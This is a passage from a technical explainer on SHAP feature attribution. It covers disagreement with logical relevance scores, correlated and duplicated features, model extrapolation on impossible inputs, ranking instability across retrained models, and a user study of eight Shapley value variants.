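Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods. Their conclusion fits the image network, where the highest overlap for any image was 0.06, so the methods never agreed on the most important pixel. It doesn't fit iris, and it is too strong for kNN, where the overlap is at least four times what random rankings would give. Agreement on the kNN models is still poor, since the means imply that the two methods chose the same top feature in at most 15 of the 50 cases for connect_4 and spectf, and at most 30 for spambase.

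The overlap can't reach 1 with these settings, though they also find it surprising that it never does. Identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. The highest overlaps they report are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two methods probably did produce identical top-five rankings in some cases.

#### Where estimation error comes in

Corral and mux6 are the clearest tests because SHAP's exact routine evaluated every coalition and nuSHAP's checks were nearly complete, as the average sample contained almost all of the 64 possible inputs. The overlap by size was 0.50 for corral and 0.69 for mux6, above the 0.30 expected by chance but well below full agreement. Most of this gap must come from the difference in definitions. Some may come from ties, since nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero, which makes their order arbitrary.

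The kNN results don't separate the causes as clearly. Those SHAP values came from the permutation routine, on models with 42 to 57 features, so they contain sampling error. The nuSHAP scores came from samples of about 9,000 to 36,000 inputs, a tiny part of the input space. A second SHAP run with a different random seed would have shown how closely SHAP's rankings agree from run to run, and so how much of the disagreement is noise.

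For the image network, both rankings are weakly supported. The SHAP values are again estimates, and the average sample had only about 2,930 inputs for 784 pixels. A coalition of a few dozen pixels could easily pass nuSHAP's check because no sampled image matched the case on all of them. The program also stopped refining its estimates at a margin of error of 0.0015 (with 98.5% probability). The scores add up to 1, so the average pixel's score is only 0.0013, and much of the ranking could be noise. An overlap of zero is therefore poor evidence about which ranking is wrong.

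The three kNN datasets differ from the others in model, number of features and SHAP routine, so the lower overlap can't be attributed to kNN itself.

### Shifts in the average, or guarantees

The main reply to the objection is that SHAP values are meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average output, not to identify guarantees. In the two-feature example, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so there is a case for giving feature 2 some credit even though feature 1's value alone guarantees the prediction. For a loan application, logical relevance is needed to find which details could change without affecting the decision, but explaining why the applicant's score is above average requires something closer to SHAP.

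Despite this reply, the two-feature example still refutes one claim made for Shapley values. As Marques-Silva points out, Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the Shapley properties ensure that a feature's contribution reflects any effect the feature has on the output.

Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge the criticism but defend SHAP by pointing to discoveries it contributed to in science, engineering and business, and to the 2017 paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour. Useful discoveries are some evidence that high-ranking features are often worth studying, but little evidence that the explanation of a particular prediction is right.

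*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries, agrees that the critique casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees. It also points out that no score that respects relevance can be fast to compute in general, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Létoffé and colleagues likewise prove that their scores are NP-hard to compute for certain logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are easy to compute.

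For kNN with Euclidean distance and a small $k$, the algorithms of Barceló and colleagues can check a guarantee against the model itself. An analyst could therefore compute SHAP and logical relevance scores exactly on a dataset with around ten features, and any disagreement between them would come only from their definitions.

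## One dataset, several models: correlated features and changing rankings

SHAP values describe one fitted model, but analysts often use them to learn about the data, for instance to find out which measurements predict a disease. This works only if other models that fit the data equally well would rank the features similarly, and they often don't when features are correlated.

### Simulations with known relevant inputs

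Delicado and Pachón-García (2025), in *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value*, compared a linear model, a kNN model and a neural network on artificial data for which they knew the relevant inputs. Each case was a curve, like a sensor reading over time, and the target depended mainly on certain stretches of it. They divided the curve into 20 equal intervals and used these as the features.

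Their Shapley values divide up a model's accuracy instead of a single prediction. The value of a coalition is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the model explains on test data when only the intervals in the coalition keep their actual values. The other intervals take their expected values given the known ones. The relevance scores therefore add up to the model's $R^2$, so their total is low when the model predicts badly.

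When the target was a weighted average of the curve, all three models gave the most relevance to the correct region. When the target was built from absolute values, the linear model gave every interval a relevance of about zero, but the kNN model and the neural network still picked out the relevant intervals, and the neural network did so more clearly.

An example with one feature shows why the linear model failed. Suppose $x$ is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the target is $|x|$. The best-fitting straight line is flat at 2/3, so a relevance of zero is correct for the linear model, even though $x$ completely determines the target in the data.

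The three models didn't fit equally well, though. With the absolute-value target, $R^2$ was 0.03 for the linear model, 0.05 for kNN and 0.34 for the neural network. The network's clearer result may simply reflect its better fit. On another type of curve, a random walk with an upward trend, kNN did slightly better than the network on the same target (0.86 against 0.83). An analyst should check a model's accuracy on held-out data before treating its ranking as evidence about the world.

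Delicado and Pachón-García also predicted the fat content of meat from the infrared light it absorbed. All three models fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the linear model, 0.98 for kNN and 0.82 for the network. The most relevant interval of wavelengths was the same in all three, 1,040 to 1,050 nanometres, and so was the least relevant interval. Because the models are so different, this agreement is better evidence about the data than any one model's ranking.

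### Two identical features

Even a perfect fit doesn't settle which features matter. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and the data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally common. The models $a$, $b$ and $(a+b)/2$ give the same output for every real case, so no test on real data can tell them apart. Their SHAP values still differ if we fill in absent features independently from the background point (0, 0):

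| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | SHAP values of $a$, $b$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

All three pairs of values are exact. They differ only because the models give different outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), two points that never occur in the data.

The conditional value function, $E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, avoids such inputs by averaging the output over real cases that match the known features. With no features known, the average output is 0. If $a$ is known to be 1, the only matching case is (1, 1), so the output is 1. The same is true for $b$. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 on average. This calculation is the same for all three models.

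*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if two models' outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the data distribution, their conditional SHAP values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. This is because each marginal contribution is the difference between two averages, and switching models changes each average by at most $\varepsilon$. Independent filling-in has no such limit, since models $a$ and $b$ always agree on real data but their SHAP values under it differ by 1.

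However, the conditional version gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. In the model $a$, feature $b$ gets 1/2, although changing $b$ never changes the output. If $b$ were a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used it directly. Independent filling-in would correctly give $b$ zero, but wouldn't reveal that $a$ is a perfect stand-in for it. Independent filling-in is better for finding out which inputs a model responds to, and the conditional version is better for finding out which features carry information about its predictions.

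### What models do with unreal inputs

A kNN model always returns an average of training labels, however far away the neighbours are. Its output therefore stays within the range of those labels, but gives no warning that the input was unrealistic. For the input (1, 0), the squared distance to a training point $(t, t)$ is

$$(1-t)^2 + t^2 = 2\big(t-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac12 .$$

Suppose the training points lie close together along the line $a = b$, and each point $(t, t)$ has the label $t$. For an input with $a + b = 1$, the nearest points are those with $t$ closest to 1/2, so the model treats the input like a case with both features at 1/2. With $k = 1$, the model is almost the same as $(a+b)/2$, and the SHAP values at (1, 1) are about 1/2 each.

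This equal split depends on the units. If we multiply $b$ by ten everywhere, all distances between real cases grow by the same factor, so no real prediction changes. But when only $a$ is known, the nearest training point is at $t = 1/101$, and the SHAP values become about 0.01 for $a$ and 0.99 for $b$. The change of units in effect turns the model $(a+b)/2$ into the model $b$. Standardising the features restores the equal split.

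A neural network extrapolates instead, and its output may have no limit. Consider

$$f(a,b) = a + c\,\text{ReLU}(a-b).$$

The second term is zero for every real case, so the training data do not constrain $c$. At (1, 0), however, the output is $1 + c$. With (0, 0) as the background, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are $1 + c/2$ and $-c/2$. If $c = 5$, they are 3.5 and −2.5, and the prediction is 1.

In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) tested this problem with a model of loan approval in which an applicant's age determines a second feature, life stage. The model outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for the rest. If age and life stage contradict each other, the model adds a constant for the life stage, multiplied by a setting $\delta$. This never happens with real applicants, so only age affects their outputs.

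Suppose the person being explained is 35 with life stage "middle", and the background is a 63-year-old with life stage "older". The constants are 0.6 for "middle" and 0.9 for "older". If $\delta = 0$, the SHAP values are correctly −1 for age and 0 for life stage. If $\delta = 10$, they are 0.5 for age and −1.5 for life stage, so life stage appears to matter most.

In the full test, 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions contained an impossible combination, and life stage ranked first more often as $\delta$ increased. A conditional method reduced the share to 4.8% but not to zero, because it had to estimate how the two features were related. RelShap, which Lee and colleagues propose, applies known rules directly and always ranked age first. For example, if the coalition contains an age of 35, RelShap sets the life stage to "middle".

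The test favours RelShap because the model behaves abnormally only on inputs that RelShap rules out. RelShap also has the same drawback as the conditional version. In the identical-features example, it would set $b$ equal to $a$ and give each feature 1/2 for all three models. Still, impossible combinations seem to be common. Across nine datasets, the average share of coalitions that broke at least one rule ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the sampling method and the rules included. Some of those rules came from patterns in the data, which can be coincidental in a small dataset.

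### A duplicated column in a nearest-neighbour model

A copied column counts twice in a kNN distance, so it can change the predictions as well as the SHAP values. If we enter feature 2 twice in the six-point example, E replaces B among the query's three nearest neighbours, and the output falls from 1 to 2/3. At the background point, B replaces E, and the output rises from 0 to 1/3. The SHAP values now have to add up to 1/3:

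| Columns and filling-in | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (all copies) | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 entered once | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Entered twice, copies filled in separately | 11/36 | −1/18 | 1/12 |
| Entered twice, copies filled in together | 1/9 | 5/18 | −1/18 |

The last two rows explain the same model and the same prediction, yet feature 2 ranks last in one and first in the other. The difference comes from inputs in which one copy is 1 and the other is 0. For example, with features 1 and 3 known, the output is 1/3 if both copies are absent, 1 if only one is known, and 2/3 if both are known. Only the input with one known copy is impossible. An analyst can avoid such inputs by removing exact copies before training, or by treating them as a single feature in the SHAP calculation.

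### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation causes a similar problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can have all three of these properties when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders:

- **Faithful:** if a feature has a higher importance score in a model, it ranks higher.
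- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The models $a$ and $b$ show why. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say $a$. If the ranking is stable, $a$ also comes first for the model $b$, where its importance is zero, so the ranking isn't faithful. A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean. The result applies to any importance score, including mean absolute SHAP values.

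The type of model affects how lopsided the scores become. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. A random forest spreads importance more evenly as trees are added, because it trains them independently. In a neural network, the split can depend on the random starting weights.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this favours whichever correlated feature the first trees use. Those trees remove much of the signal that the features share, and what remains slightly favours the feature already in use. In theory, at a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature should appear in about 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but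 the measured ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They say the rankings change when an analyst retrains a gradient-boosted model with a different random seed. They consider 68% a lower bound because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold. The figure is a share of datasets, not of features.

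The theory predicts that two correlated features are equally likely to rank in either order if they play the same role, and a very strong correlation can have the same result even if their effects differ. But not every correlated pair is this unpredictable. In simulations with groups of five correlated features, the order of a pair flipped 16% to 19% of the time. It is unclear how large a real difference in effects must be to settle the order. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects that differed by 0.2, one experiment found that the order flipped 48% of the time, while another found no flips.

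#### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their importance scores. With 25 models, the flip rate in the simulations fell to between 3% and 4%. On breast cancer data, a version that trains 200 models and averages at most 30 of them raised a score for the consistency of rankings between runs to 0.925, from 0.376 for a single model. A larger model is not a substitute for averaging, since a single model with about as many trees as all 200 combined did worst in the comparison.

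Averaging SHAP values across models describes the group of models rather than the one in use. For models $a$ and $b$, the average is 1/2 for each feature, which is wrong for both models. The average is useful to an analyst who wants to learn about the data, but a bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant needs that model's SHAP values.

#### Conditional values narrow the gap

The impossibility result also covers conditional SHAP values when the two features play the same role. But it concerns only the order of the features, and the gap between their values can be much smaller. Suppose $a$ and $b$ follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. If $b = 1$, the expected value of $a$ is 0.9. At (1, 1), the conditional SHAP values of $a$ and $b$ are 0.55 and 0.45 for the model that outputs $a$, and 0.45 and 0.55 for the model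 that outputs $b$. The two models still rank the features in opposite orders, but the values differ by only 0.1, compared with 1 when missing features are filled in independently with their means.

Caraker and colleagues conclude from an experiment that switching to conditional SHAP brings no benefit near the point where rankings become unstable. The experiment doesn't support this, because it used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which they acknowledge isn't a true conditional method.

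#### Nearest neighbours have no random seed

The result does not apply to methods that always produce the same model, such as kNN. The same training data, $k$ and feature units always give the same kNN predictions, apart from differences in how the software breaks ties in distance. The exact SHAP ranking can therefore change only if the analyst changes the data, the settings or the value function. Estimates from sampled coalitions can still vary from run to run.

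This doesn't make a kNN ranking more reliable as evidence about the data. In the identical-features example, a change of units moved nearly all the credit to one feature without changing any real prediction. An analyst can check how much a ranking depends on the particular training cases by refitting the model on random resamples of them and repeating the SHAP calculation.

### How analysts judged eight versions of Shapley values

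Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of value function matters to people reading the results. They recruited 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases such as loan applications and card payments were risky. The participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a gradient-boosted model. In most conditions they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest attributions, computed with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The study collected 3,735 case reviews.

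None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

Participants found explanations clearest from the version that draws each absent feature separately from that feature's own values. Their odds of calling an explanation clear were 52% higher than average with this version. The version that replaces absent features with zeros did worst, with odds 43% below average. The clearest version breaks even the relationships among the absent features, so realistic inputs weren't what made an explanation seem clear.

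Three versions raised confidence the most. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% higher for the conditional version, 55% higher for one that fills in values from cases with a different prediction, and 49% higher for one that uses each feature's mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may increase people's trust in a model without improving their decisions.

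The comparison between versions is less controlled than the design intended, because the explanations also differed in accuracy. To produce them quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. For the conditional version, the network's top feature matched that of a slower Kernel SHAP calculation only 63% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the version that participants found clearest. The conditional version, which raised confidence the most, therefore often ranked the wrong feature first, even by its own definition.
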